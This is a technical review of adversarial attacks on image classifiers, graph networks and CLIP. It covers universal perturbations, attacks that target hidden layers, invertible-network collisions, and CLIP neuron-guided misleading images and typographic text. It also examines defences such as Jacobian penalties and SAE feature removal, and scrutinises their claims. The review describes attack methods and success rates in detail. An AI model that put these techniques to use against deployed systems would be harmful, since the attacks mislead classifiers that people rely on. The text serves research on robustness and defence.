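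Many recent universal attacks don't use a hidden layer's Jacobian. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) optimises the perturbation while also varying the model's weights and the data. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which studies networks that recover messages from noisy signals, is closer to the singular-vector method. One of its attacks applies PCA to the loss gradients of many samples. This is essentially the stacked problem with p = q = 2 if each sample's Jacobian has a single row, its loss gradient.

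Universal attacks generally do less damage than attacks designed for each image. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025), the most robust of eight ResNet50 models lost 38% of its ImageNet accuracy under universal attacks and 54% under attacks designed for each image.

### Where the linear approximation fails

In a ReLU network the Jacobian has a simple form. If W_1, …, W_l are the weight matrices up to layer l, then

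J = D_l W_l … D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1

where each D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every unit that is on and 0 for every unit that is off. As long as no unit switches, J(x) d gives the movement exactly. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) makes the equivalent point that the second derivatives of a ReLU classifier are zero almost everywhere. All of the error therefore comes from units that switch on or off between x and x + d.

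Suppose h_1 = ReLU(2x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = ReLU(x_2). At x = (0.2, 0.05) both units are on, and the Jacobian is [[2, 1], [0, 1]], as before. With a budget of 0.1, adding (0.1, 0.1) moves h by the predicted 0.316, but subtracting it moves h by 0.304, because the second unit reaches zero partway. With a budget of 0.5, the prediction is 1.58 in both directions. Adding (0.5, 0.5) moves h by that amount, but subtracting it switches both units off and moves h by only 0.45. The error from subtracting grows with the budget, so the two signs of a singular vector no longer move h equally far.

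The Jacobian can also underestimate what an attack could do, because it leaves out the movement from units that the perturbation would switch on, as in the earlier two-unit example. Khrulkov and Oseledets used the singular value to measure how strongly a perturbation disturbs a layer, but it gives the movement the Jacobian predicts, not the actual movement at a budget of 10.

The approximation is less reliable for deeper layers, because J then depends on more units and a switch in any layer changes the whole product. This may be why layers near the input gave the best perturbations in both studies. Kuvshinova and colleagues instead take the pattern as support for the idea that a perturbation of a hidden layer propagates through the rest of the network. An early perturbation might then do more damage because it has more layers left to grow through. The experiments do not distinguish between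 the two explanations.

Results on graph neural networks give an idea of how much a single linearisation can cost. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, from each node's features and those of its neighbours. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, removed the ReLUs, which makes the Jacobian the same for every input. The change that moves the output furthest then has an exact formula:

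D = δ v wᵀ

Each row of D is the change to one node's features, and δ is the total L2 budget. w is the leading singular vector of the product of the weight matrices. v is a unit vector whose entries are proportional to the square root of one plus each node's number of neighbours, so the nodes with the most neighbours change most.

They applied this formula to ordinary networks with the ReLUs in place, trying both signs and keeping the better one. With δ = 10, accuracy fell by 57 percentage points on the Cora-ML citation network and by 44 on PubMed. PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each of its 40 steps, reduced accuracy by 76 and 64 points. Most of PGD's advantage probably comes from linearising repeatedly, because a single step along the loss gradient reduced accuracy by 50 and 48 points, about as much as the formula did. Part of the gap could also arise because PGD raises the loss,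 while the formula only maximises movement.

### Why a large movement need not change the class

The later layers respond to the direction of a change in h as well as its length. In the small example, suppose the margin of the wrong class over the right one is h_1 − 3h_2 plus a constant. The singular vector's change, (0.1, 0.1), moves h by (0.3, 0.1), which leaves the margin the same because 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The change (0.1, −0.1) moves h by (0.1, −0.1), less than half as far, but raises the margin by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. An attacker who knows the margin's weights u = (1, −3) should use 0.1 · sign(Jᵀu), which gives this second change. This formula is the L-infinity counterpart of the one Stevinson and colleagues derived for their linear bottleneck.

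Mafi and colleagues make the same substitution when they attack a chosen node, replacing the leading singular vector with the direction that favours the runner-up class over the correct one. They converted the result into five changes to the node's own yes-or-no features, which changed the prediction for 23% of targets on the Cora citation network. Nettack, an established gradient-based attack, changed the prediction for 19.5% and took about 70 times as long.

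In each VGG network, the pooling layer had the lowest singular value but produced the highest fooling rate. Khrulkov and Oseledets accept that a layer with a higher singular value is not necessarily better to attack. They see a rough correspondence between singular values and fooling rates across networks, and write that VGG-19 generally has larger singular values and a higher best fooling rate than VGG-16. However, at the four layers in the table, VGG-16's singular values are 1.5 to 2 times as large as VGG-19's.

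The singular value also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing a ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but makes the singular value at that layer ten times smaller. Comparisons between layers or networks must account for this.

Random movement would rarely fool a classifier. The fooling rates may be high because the perturbation moves h so far that some part of the movement usually affects the margin. In the example Khrulkov and Oseledets plotted, as the perturbation grew, the top class's probability fell until it roughly equalled the second class's. They also saw the top probability fall sharply in some cases where the prediction did not change.

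### Penalising the Jacobian during training

If attacks work because the network amplifies small changes, training it to amplify them less should help. Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed adding ‖J(x)‖_q^q to the training loss for a few layers near the input, but left the experiment to future work. Penalising derivatives is an older idea, which *DREG* (2026) traces to contractive autoencoders and double backpropagation. *DREG* proposes a penalty for each layer that gives more weight to units where the activation function is steeper. For ReLU, this covers only the units that are on, so an attack could still exploit the others by switching them on.

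Tsyganov and colleagues compared several penalties on the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the pixels, using a WideResNet image classifier. On CIFAR-100, penalising the largest singular value did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 75.7% with the penalty and 75.5% without. It also gave no protection, since accuracy under FGSM was 23.3% with the penalty and 24.4% without. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 20.0% with the penalty and 20.2% without.

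A measurement in the same paper may explain the failure, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. The Jacobian's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one, was about 32 on CIFAR-100 without a penalty. The most stretched direction therefore accounted for only about 3% of that sum, and an attacker had many others to use. The penalty that Tsyganov and colleagues recommend limits the largest effect any single pixel has on the class scores. It raised accuracy under PGD from 11.7% to 14.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 20.2% to 23.4% on Tiny ImageNet. These gains are small, and the attack was weak, with only two PGD steps and a limit of 2/255. A penalty on gradients could also make them less useful to an attacker without making the network more robust, and ruling this out would require a stronger adaptive attack.

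Mafi and colleagues identify a more basic problem. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the worst allowed change moves the margin by 3. Halving the weights in the last layer reduces these numbers to 1 and 1.5, so the largest singular value halves and the attack still succeeds. They instead penalise changes in the network's output when they add or subtract their worst-case perturbation, which they recompute at every training step. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the attack at δ = 10:

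| Citation network | Clean, standard training | Clean, with penalty | Attacked, standard training | Attacked, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| CiteSeer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

On Cora, the network loses half a point on clean data and gains 25 points under attack. On PubMed, it loses slightly more on clean data than it gains under attack. The table covers only the attack that the networks were trained to resist, and Mafi and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks along other directions. The WideResNet stretched many directions, so such attacks could be much more effective.

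In transformers, attention layers add another source of stretching through softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that add up to 1. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) penalises an upper bound on the largest singular value of softmax's Jacobian, which pushes the weights to be either nearly equal or concentrated on one position. This singular value is 1/n when n weights are equal and 0 when all the weight is on one position. It is largest, at 1/2, when the weight is split evenly between two positions, and a small change in the scores can then shift attention from one to the other.

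All these penalties measure the Jacobian only at the training inputs. A guarantee for every input requires the largest Jacobian norm over the whole input space. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses this norm to express the Lipschitz constant, the most by which a network can magnify any change. Adversarial training does not rely on one linearisation, because it searches the whole allowed set for a damaging change. Tsyganov and colleagues cite a theorem by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann that formally connects adversarial training to penalising a (p,q)-norm of the Jacobian. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) cites research by Mummadi and colleagues reporting that adversarial training also works against universal perturbations.

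## Finding an input that produces a chosen hidden-layer change

The singular-vector method finds the input change that moves a hidden layer furthest, but it doesn't let the attacker choose where the layer ends up. Someone who works with components needs that choice, so they pick a target vector h* at the hidden layer, perhaps one with a single coefficient raised, and look for an input change d such that g(x + d) = h*. Researchers have tried searching for d step by step, generating the image from a hidden layer of a second network, and building a network that runs backwards as easily as forwards.

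### Matching another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and an unrelated guide image x_g, and used gradients to solve

minimise ‖g(x + d) − g(x_g)‖² subject to ‖d‖_∞ ≤ δ

The limit δ was usually 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the method as a reformulation of the earlier L-BFGS attack that targets hidden activations instead of the output.

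In the two-unit network from earlier, with h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2), the source (0.5, 1) has representation (1.5, 0) and the guide (1, 0.5) has representation (1.5, 0.5). If each input coordinate can change by at most 0.4, the best input is (0.9, 0.6), whose representation (1.5, 0.3) leaves 40% of the original distance to the guide. But a gradient search that starts at the source stays there, because h_1 already matches the guide and the second unit is off, so the gradient is zero.

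Large networks have many more units, and the search rarely got stuck. Sabour and colleagues worked mostly with CaffeNet, a convolutional classifier, and its layer FC7, which has 4,096 entries and comes just before the class scores. The table gives the average distance from the attacked image to the guide, as a fraction of the distance from source to guide:

| Pixel limit δ | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
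|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, trained network | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| FC7, random orthonormal weights | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FC7, ordinary random weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Second convolution, trained network | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

At δ = 10, the changes were barely visible and contained no recognisable trace of the guide. In a test on 100 random pairs, the network gave the attacked image the guide's class in 95 cases and never the source's class. For 71% of pairs, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours at FC7. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to natural images near the guide. The attacked images matched this model well, but images from an ordinary attack on the class label did not. A detector that checks only for unusual vectors at FC7 would therefore detect few of these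 attacks. The attacked images' representations at earlier layers still resembled the source's, so comparing layers might work better.

The search depends on switching units on and off. Of the FC7 units active in either the source or the attacked image, only 12% were active in both, compared with 39% for the attack on the label. This is probably why a version that linearised the network only once, at the source, never reduced the distance below 80% of its original value.

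These results limit what one can infer about an image from its hidden vector. If the source is a car and the guide is a dog, a decomposition of FC7 will correctly describe the vector as having the components of a dog. Those components get their usual meanings from natural images, but an attacker can produce the same coefficients without anything a person would call a dog. Matching also worked in untrained networks, so it does not require learned features. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be partly responsible. Layer size does not by itself determine how easy a layer is to match. Small layers might be expected to be easier, since the input has about 155,000 numbers and FC7 only 4,096, but a later layer with 43,264 entries was no easier to match than the second convolution, which has 186,624.

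The method guarantees that no pixel changes by more than δ, but not that the search comes close to its target. The remaining distance limits the error in each component, because the dot products of a unit vector v_j with two vectors differ by at most the distance between those vectors. If source and guide are 10 apart and the attack leaves 12% of that distance, each component is within 1.2 of the guide's. A component that is the same in source and guide can still change by up to 1.2, and the objective limits that change only through the overall distance.

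One could run the same search with the target g(x) + c v_j, which changes one component and keeps the rest, but there may be no input that produces this edited vector. Sabour and colleagues did not face this problem because they used only the representations of real images as targets. The guide image produces its target exactly, so the search can fail only if the pixel budget is too small or it misses a solution within the budget.

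For low-resolution images and handwritten digits, the researchers sometimes had to raise the limit until traces of the guide became visible. A match on one network also did not carry over to others, which on average misclassified 54% of the attacked images, but usually not as the guide's class. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that a single target image usually represents its class poorly, mainly because objects' positions vary between images. Its method instead trains a generator whose perturbations reproduce the target's features.

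Later experiments show that matching a whole representation is much harder than changing a class. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) studies images optimised to reproduce a reference image's activations. Limiting pixel changes to 8/255 made the matching much less successful, though the images still often caused misclassifications. An exact match is even harder. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tried to give one image the same compressed code as another. PGD mostly failed within a perturbation budget of 0.1. When the budget was relaxed until 5% of attempts succeeded, the attacked image's similarity to its source fell to 0.02, where 1 means identical. The paper's own attack did better than PGD.

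Moving a representation away from its original neighbours takes a much smaller change to the input than producing a chosen hidden-layer change. In *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips*, Niccoli et al. (2026) perturb photographs to stop software from working out where they were taken. Even with a small pixel budget (ε = 2), an attacked photograph's nearest neighbours in two geolocation systems showed places very different from the one in the photograph.

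### Changing features inside an image decoder

A decoder avoids the search for a matching input, because it already computes an image from a hidden vector. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, used encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder turns an image into a short code z and a decoder D turns the code back into an image. They cut the decoder into two parts, D_1 and D_2, and added a perturbation p between them:

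x′ = D_2(D_1(z) + p)

They then looked for the p that keeps x′ closest to the original while making a separate classifier misclassify x′. Text-guided image generation is another way to change an image's content without editing its pixels directly.

If the decoder is cut near the code, even a small p can change what the image shows, while near the output p amounts to pixel noise. Čermák and Adam chose the middle layers as a compromise. In one example, perturbing the first intermediate layer of the BigBiGAN decoder turned a bird completely black against a uniform background. Perturbing the third layer instead gave a difference image that barely showed the bird's outline.

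The algorithm starts from a p that already causes the desired error and then reduces the distance to the original. For example, to make a classifier classify a dog as broccoli, it starts from a picture of broccoli. Whenever a step would restore the correct class, the algorithm moves back in a straight line towards the previous point until the image is misclassified again. Every intermediate image is therefore a successful attack. Many of the changes in the final ImageNet images had a visible meaning, such as a different texture in a dog's fur, lighter grass, or a longer or thicker beak on a bird. Čermák and Adam picked these animal pictures by hand, but they chose the handwritten digits at random.

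On the digits, they compared their attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack on pixels. They measured both L2 distance and Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to rearrange the brightness of one image into that of the other. The table shows averages over 90 digits for untargeted attacks:

| Distance and classifier | Carlini–Wagner | Decoder, minimising L2 | Decoder, minimising Wasserstein |
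|---|---|---|---|
| L2, standard | 7.85 | 15.28 | 20.87 |
| L2, adversarially trained | 17.36 | 22.78 | 24.68 |
| Wasserstein, standard | 1.77 | 1.49 | 0.08 |
| Wasserstein, adversarially trained | 0.78 | 2.48 | 0.19 |

The pixel attack always had the smallest L2 distance, as expected, because it can make changes the decoder cannot produce. The decoder attack moved brightness over much shorter distances when it minimised those distances directly. Its changes followed the edges of the digits, while the Carlini–Wagner changes on the standard classifier looked like scattered noise.

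Čermák and Adam also looked at the least significant bit of each pixel, which shows whether its value from 0 to 255 is odd or even. The pixel attack disturbed the pattern of these bits and the decoder attack preserved it, so a simple check could detect only the pixel attack. But on the adversarially trained classifier, the pixel attack also preserved the pattern, and its changes moved towards the edges. The decoder attack's advantage therefore depends partly on the classifier, and evading this check is little evidence that it would evade stronger detectors.

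The decoder method guarantees a misclassified image. It is designed to keep the input change small but sets no upper limit on it. It also does not deliberately hold any component fixed, because p can point in any direction. If an attacker restricted p to a single component, the decoder would produce the corresponding image directly. But that component would belong to the decoder, and changing it might change several of the classifier's own components. The attack also works only on images the decoder can produce, so for a real photograph it starts from a reconstruction.

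### Inverting the network exactly

If the two-unit network had no ReLUs, one could solve for the input directly. Let z_1 = x_1 + x_2 and z_2 = x_1 − x_2, and suppose the classifier uses only z_1. The inputs (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) give (z_1, z_2) values of (1.5, 0.5) and (1.1, −0.7). Combining z_1 from the first with z_2 from the second gives (1.5, −0.7), which the input (0.4, 1.1) produces exactly. This input has the same score as the first input but is much closer to the second.

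Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, did the same with images. They built a deep network F in which every layer is invertible, so z = F(x) has as many entries as the image and loses nothing. A chosen group of entries, z_s, serves as the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n, which they call nuisance variables. To combine images a and b, they computed

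x′ = F⁻¹(z_s(a), z_n(b))

On ImageNet, the network's error was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7% and ResNet18's 30.4%. But x′ looked like image b and had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as image a. The researchers could give almost any image the class scores of any other.

This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, because the correct class changes and the prediction stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues call the cause excessive invariance. Their example is the task of classifying points on two spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. A classifier that calculates a point's distance from the centre using only 99 coordinates can still classify ordinary test points perfectly. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the last coordinate, and the classifier's answer won't change.

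The failure also occurs in networks that are not invertible. Jacobsen and colleagues used 3,000 gradient steps to make one image's class scores match another's in an ordinary ResNet152. This is essentially the method of Sabour and colleagues applied to the output without a limit on pixel changes, and it produced the same kind of images.

Exact inversion lets an attacker change any entry of z, hold the others fixed and calculate the input that produces the result. However, the required input change may be large. If a layer computes (x_1, 0.1x_2), raising the second output by 0.1 requires raising x_2 by 1. An arbitrary combination of entries may also produce an unnatural image, and the ImageNet images sometimes had coloured artefacts.

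### Training the scores to use more of the image

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It rewards the scores for predicting the label but doesn't require them to use all the evidence. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, the information in the image about the label y splits into two parts:

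I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Once z_s predicts the label on the training data, the loss is low, even if z_n contains a second, independent set of evidence about the label. In a network trained on handwritten digits, a new classifier given only z_n had an error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% error of the original scores.

Their alternative objective adds this second classifier to the training. Let P be the probability that the class scores give to the correct label, and Q the probability that the nuisance classifier gives to it. The loss is

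−log P + log Q

The nuisance classifier learns to maximise the loss, and the main network learns to minimise it. With P = 0.9 and Q = 0.8, the loss is −0.12. If the main network removes enough evidence from z_n to reduce Q to 0.1, the loss falls to −2.20. Another term encourages the entries of z_n to be independent of each other and of the scores.

With this training, swapping in another digit's nuisance variables changed only the style of the digit and not which digit it was. The error of the main scores hardly changed, at 0.38%, while the error of the nuisance classifier rose to 27.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they had removed most of the label information from z_n. But the nuisance classifier was still right 72% of the time, and guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. This matters for their theorem, which assumes that z_n contains no label information at all. Under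 that and two further assumptions, the proof shows that the scores capture all the label information in an altered image. (The theorem as stated promises all the information in the original image, which the proof does not establish.)

They also trained networks on digits with an added clue to the class, then changed the clue at test time. When the clue was the position of a single pixel, which they removed for testing, the new objective reduced the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%. When it was a background texture, which they shuffled, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The paper's headline improvement of up to 38 points is relative to an ordinary ResNet, so part of it comes from the different architecture. All the tests of the new objective used handwritten digits.

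The original attack put no limit on the input change, but *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same failure occurs within the small changes that ordinary attacks allow. Classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more vulnerable to it than undefended ones. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer constant for every allowed change, so the answer may stay the same even when a change alters the true class.

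In 2023, Feather and colleagues generated images to match a reference image's representation at successive layers of image classifiers, an experiment summarised in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). People could recognise some of the images matched at early layers, but those matched at deep layers looked like noise. Adversarial training did the most to make the images recognisable, but did not fully solve the problem. The noise may be partly due to the search method. Using a gradient-free search, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found images that a standard ResNet50 treated as equivalent at a late layer. Other networks recognised these images much more easily than those found with gradients, even though the gradient-free images were further from the reference.

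Preprocessing alone can produce an exact collision, so an invertible network is not always required. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs pairs of images that have different correct answers but become identical when a vision-language model's preprocessing shrinks them. As with the collisions that Bhagoji and colleagues measured, no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

### Using hidden layers without a target

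An attacker who only wants an error doesn't need to fix h* at all. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, use hidden layers to choose better steps for an attack on the pixels. They freeze the network and train a small linear classifier on the output of each hidden block. At each step, they combine the scores of the most useful hidden classifier with those of the network:

z = β z_out/σ_out + (1 − β) z_hid/σ_hid

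Here σ is the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and dividing by it keeps the gradients from vanishing when the network is very confident. The attack then follows the gradient of the loss on z. Once the hidden classifier is wrong, β becomes 1 and the attack concentrates on the output.

Yu and colleagues tested 20 published defences on CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of about 8/255. Several were far weaker than their reported robustness:

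| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | 52.94 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 40.22 | 39.77 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.09 |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.21 |

AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that does not use hidden layers, had already revealed most of the defences' weakness. LAFEAT lowered accuracy further on every defence, but by at most 2.4 percentage points. LAFEAT also had an advantage in this comparison, because the version in the table allows up to 100,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. A version limited to 6,000 passes still beat AutoAttack on every defence, usually by a small margin. When the researchers removed parts of the attack in turn, removing the hidden features made the largest difference.

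They also adversarially trained the hidden classifiers together with the network. Robust accuracy under the strongest attack rose only from 41.05% to 41.26%, though clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 83.5%.

LAFEAT keeps every pixel within its limit but guarantees nothing about the components, because any change that reduces the correct class's lead in the hidden classifier serves the attack. *FSPGD* (2025), which attacks networks that label every pixel of an image, also has no target but does not train extra classifiers. It pushes the features at each position away from their clean values and makes features from the same class less alike. It uses one network to produce an image intended to fool others as well.

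Attacks that target only the output can change many components. *Line of Sight* (2025) used PGD to change a vision-language model's answer about an image, then compared the SAE coefficients before and after. The attack usually changed hundreds of them, and those that changed most had no clear relation to the new answer. The perturbations also tended to fail when the prompt changed.

### Working directly on the features

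*CrACK* (2026) studies an attack that changes features directly instead of through the input. It considers systems in which several vision models send their features to each other over a network, where an attacker on the connection can rewrite them. The image does not change, and each model's own output remains correct. The attacker can choose any vector as the target, but needs access to the system's internal traffic.

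Defenders can use the same shortcut in training. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) studies detectors that use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to identify AI-generated images. Gradients through that model take a lot of computation, so for some detectors the researchers perturbed the features instead of the pixels. They converted each pixel limit to an approximate feature limit, such as 0.0089 for 8/255. The two limits cannot match exactly, because the feature limit may include vectors that no allowed image produces and exclude some that allowed images can produce. The researchers therefore measured the final robustness with a 100-step attack on the pixels.

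## Components of CLIP used to make misleading images and to resist them

Gradient search, decoding and exact inversion all start from a numerical target. With CLIP, an attacker can instead describe a component in ordinary words and give that description to an image generator. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors in one shared space. Training on captioned images makes the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions. CLIP can classify an image by encoding a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class and picking the sentence whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those particular classes.

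The image encoders discussed here are vision transformers, which have a vector for each patch of the image and one for an extra position, the class token. In each layer, several attention heads move information between positions before the MLP block. A final matrix, P, converts the class token's vector into the image's vector in the shared space.

### The effect of one neuron on the output

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes individual MLP neurons by what they add to the image's vector. A neuron's direct contribution to the output is nearly the same for every image, so it reveals little about the neuron. Replacing the neuron's activation with an average measures its total effect, but other neurons often compensate for the change. The paper therefore measures the second-order effect, the part of the neuron's contribution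 that passes through the attention heads of later layers and then directly to the output.

When the neuron has activation p_i at position i, it adds p_i u to that position's vector, where u is fixed by the weights. A later head k gives position i an attention weight A_(k,i), multiplies its vector by a matrix M_k, and adds the result to the class token. Leaving out normalisation, the second-order effect on image x is

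φ(x) = Σ_k ( Σ_i A_(k,i) p_i ) P M_k u

Only the number in brackets depends on the image. If there were a single later head, φ(x) would always lie along the fixed vector P M_k u. With several heads, φ(x) is a weighted sum of fixed vectors with varying weights, so its direction can change, but not much if the vectors are similar or one head dominates. For example, if two heads have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), weights of 1 and 1 give (1.8, 0.6), while weights of 2 and 1 give (2.8, 0.6), a change in direction of only about 6 degrees.

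Gandelsman and colleagues tested how well a single direction can represent each neuron's effect in ViT-B-32, a CLIP model with 12 layers. For each neuron, they took the images with the largest effects and used PCA to find the main direction r. They then approximated φ(x) as a coefficient times r plus a constant. Making this replacement for all the neurons in a layer barely changed ImageNet accuracy. At layer 9, the first principal component explained only 48.2% of the variance (11.0% for total effects), so the approximation discards a lot of variation that matters little for classification.

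The neurons in layers 8 to 10 mattered most, and each one had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend.

### Describing the direction in words

Because r lies in the space that images share with texts, one can approximate it by a sum of text vectors:

r ≈ γ_1 T(t_1) + γ_2 T(t_2) + … + γ_m T(t_m)

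T(t_j) is the vector of a word or phrase t_j, and the coefficients γ_j may be negative. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the phrases by orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the phrase that best matches the part of r still unexplained and then recalculates the coefficients. They tried common English words and about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. With 128 phrases per neuron, accuracy was close to the original model's.

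The top words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effects included cars and boats. Another neuron's list combined "snowy" and "frost" with "closings" and "advent". The top words generally matched the top images, but words further down the lists are less certain. ViT-B-32's shared space has 512 dimensions, so 128 phrases chosen from tens of thousands can fit many directions fairly well, and some of the phrases may be there only to improve the fit.

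### Turning the words into misleading images

If one neuron responds to both boats and cars, adding a boat to a picture may make CLIP more likely to label it "automobile". Elhage and colleagues studied this kind of interference between features in small networks, but here the attacker exploits it by adding recognisable objects to the picture.

To make CLIP confuse a horse with an automobile, let v = T(automobile) − T(horse). The method picks the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions r_n have the largest dot products with v, whether positive or negative. It then scores each word j by

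Σ_n γ_(j,n) (v · r_n)

where γ_(j,n) is the word's coefficient in neuron n's description. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "yacht" has a coefficient of 0.4 in a neuron with v · r = 0.3, and −0.1 in another with v · r = 0.2. Its score is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. A high score means that the word appears in neurons that favour the wrong class.

Gandelsman and colleagues removed synonyms of the wrong class, then gave the 25 best words to the language model LLaMA3. They asked it for short image descriptions that included the correct class and as many of the words as possible, but not the wrong class. A text-to-image model, DeepFloyd IF, produced ten images for each of ten descriptions. The researchers then discarded by hand any image that contained the wrong class or lacked the correct one.

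They repeated the procedure three times for each of five pairs of classes, with three baselines. One used random neurons, another described neurons by their total effects instead of their second-order effects, and the third skipped the neurons and took the words whose own text vectors were closest to v. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100, that fooled CLIP:

| Shown → predicted | Random neurons | Total effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
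|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order method did best on every pair, averaging 9.7 successes, compared with about 2 for each of the two stronger baselines. Its advantage over using similar words suggests that the neurons reveal associations that the text vectors alone do not. The evidence is weakest for bird and frog, where the standard deviations over three runs were 4.5 and 2.9. Most success rates were low, but an attacker can easily generate many images and keep the ones that work.

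CLIP had only two classes to choose from, which probably made it easier to mislead. When a picture contains a small horse among many other objects, neither "horse" nor "automobile" describes it well, but CLIP still has to choose one. The prompt also suggested representing a place by a sign with its name on it, so some of the images may have misled CLIP through written words, which it is known to over-rely on.

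Using an image generator avoids having to find a small input change that produces a chosen hidden vector. The generator makes a new image, visibly different from any original, so there is no perturbation d and no limit on its size. But the attacker loses control of the coefficients, because the image may not activate the intended neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues also note that the language model may omit important words, the generator may leave out objects, and neurons may suppress one another. The low success rates are therefore not surprising, and they are little evidence of whether CLIP would resist a small change to a given photograph.

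The attack targeted an undefended model. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest fine-tuning CLIP on the generated images but leave this for future work, so both the defence and attacks adapted to it remain untested.

### Written words that override the picture

CLIP learned to read text in images while training on images paired with captions. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed that writing a word on an object or image could make CLIP predict the word instead of the object. This typographic attack requires no gradients or knowledge of the model and can be done with a sticky note.

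Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to remove the components that represent written text. They trained an SAE on the activations of ViT-B-32, expanding each 768-entry vector into 49,152 coefficients. They then compared ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, with a copy in which they had added a misleading word to every image. A feature counted as typographic if

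average a_j with text − average a_j without text > τ

With τ = 1, a feature that averages 1.4 on the altered images and 0.2 on the originals qualifies, while one that averages 3.0 and 2.5 does not. They also added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected feature's direction. They then set the coefficients of the resulting 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero at the last layer.

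They compared the results with Defense-Prefix, introduced by Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui in 2023, which inserts a learned token before each class name in the text encoder. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three collections of typographic attacks. The one called Disentangling comes from Joanna Materzyńska and colleagues:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
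| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features removed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 percentage points. On its own, the defence beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, although Joseph and colleagues describe it as state of the art. PAINT has 110 images, so a one-point lead is about one image. Combining the two defences gives more convincing results, especially on Disentangling, and works because they change different encoders.

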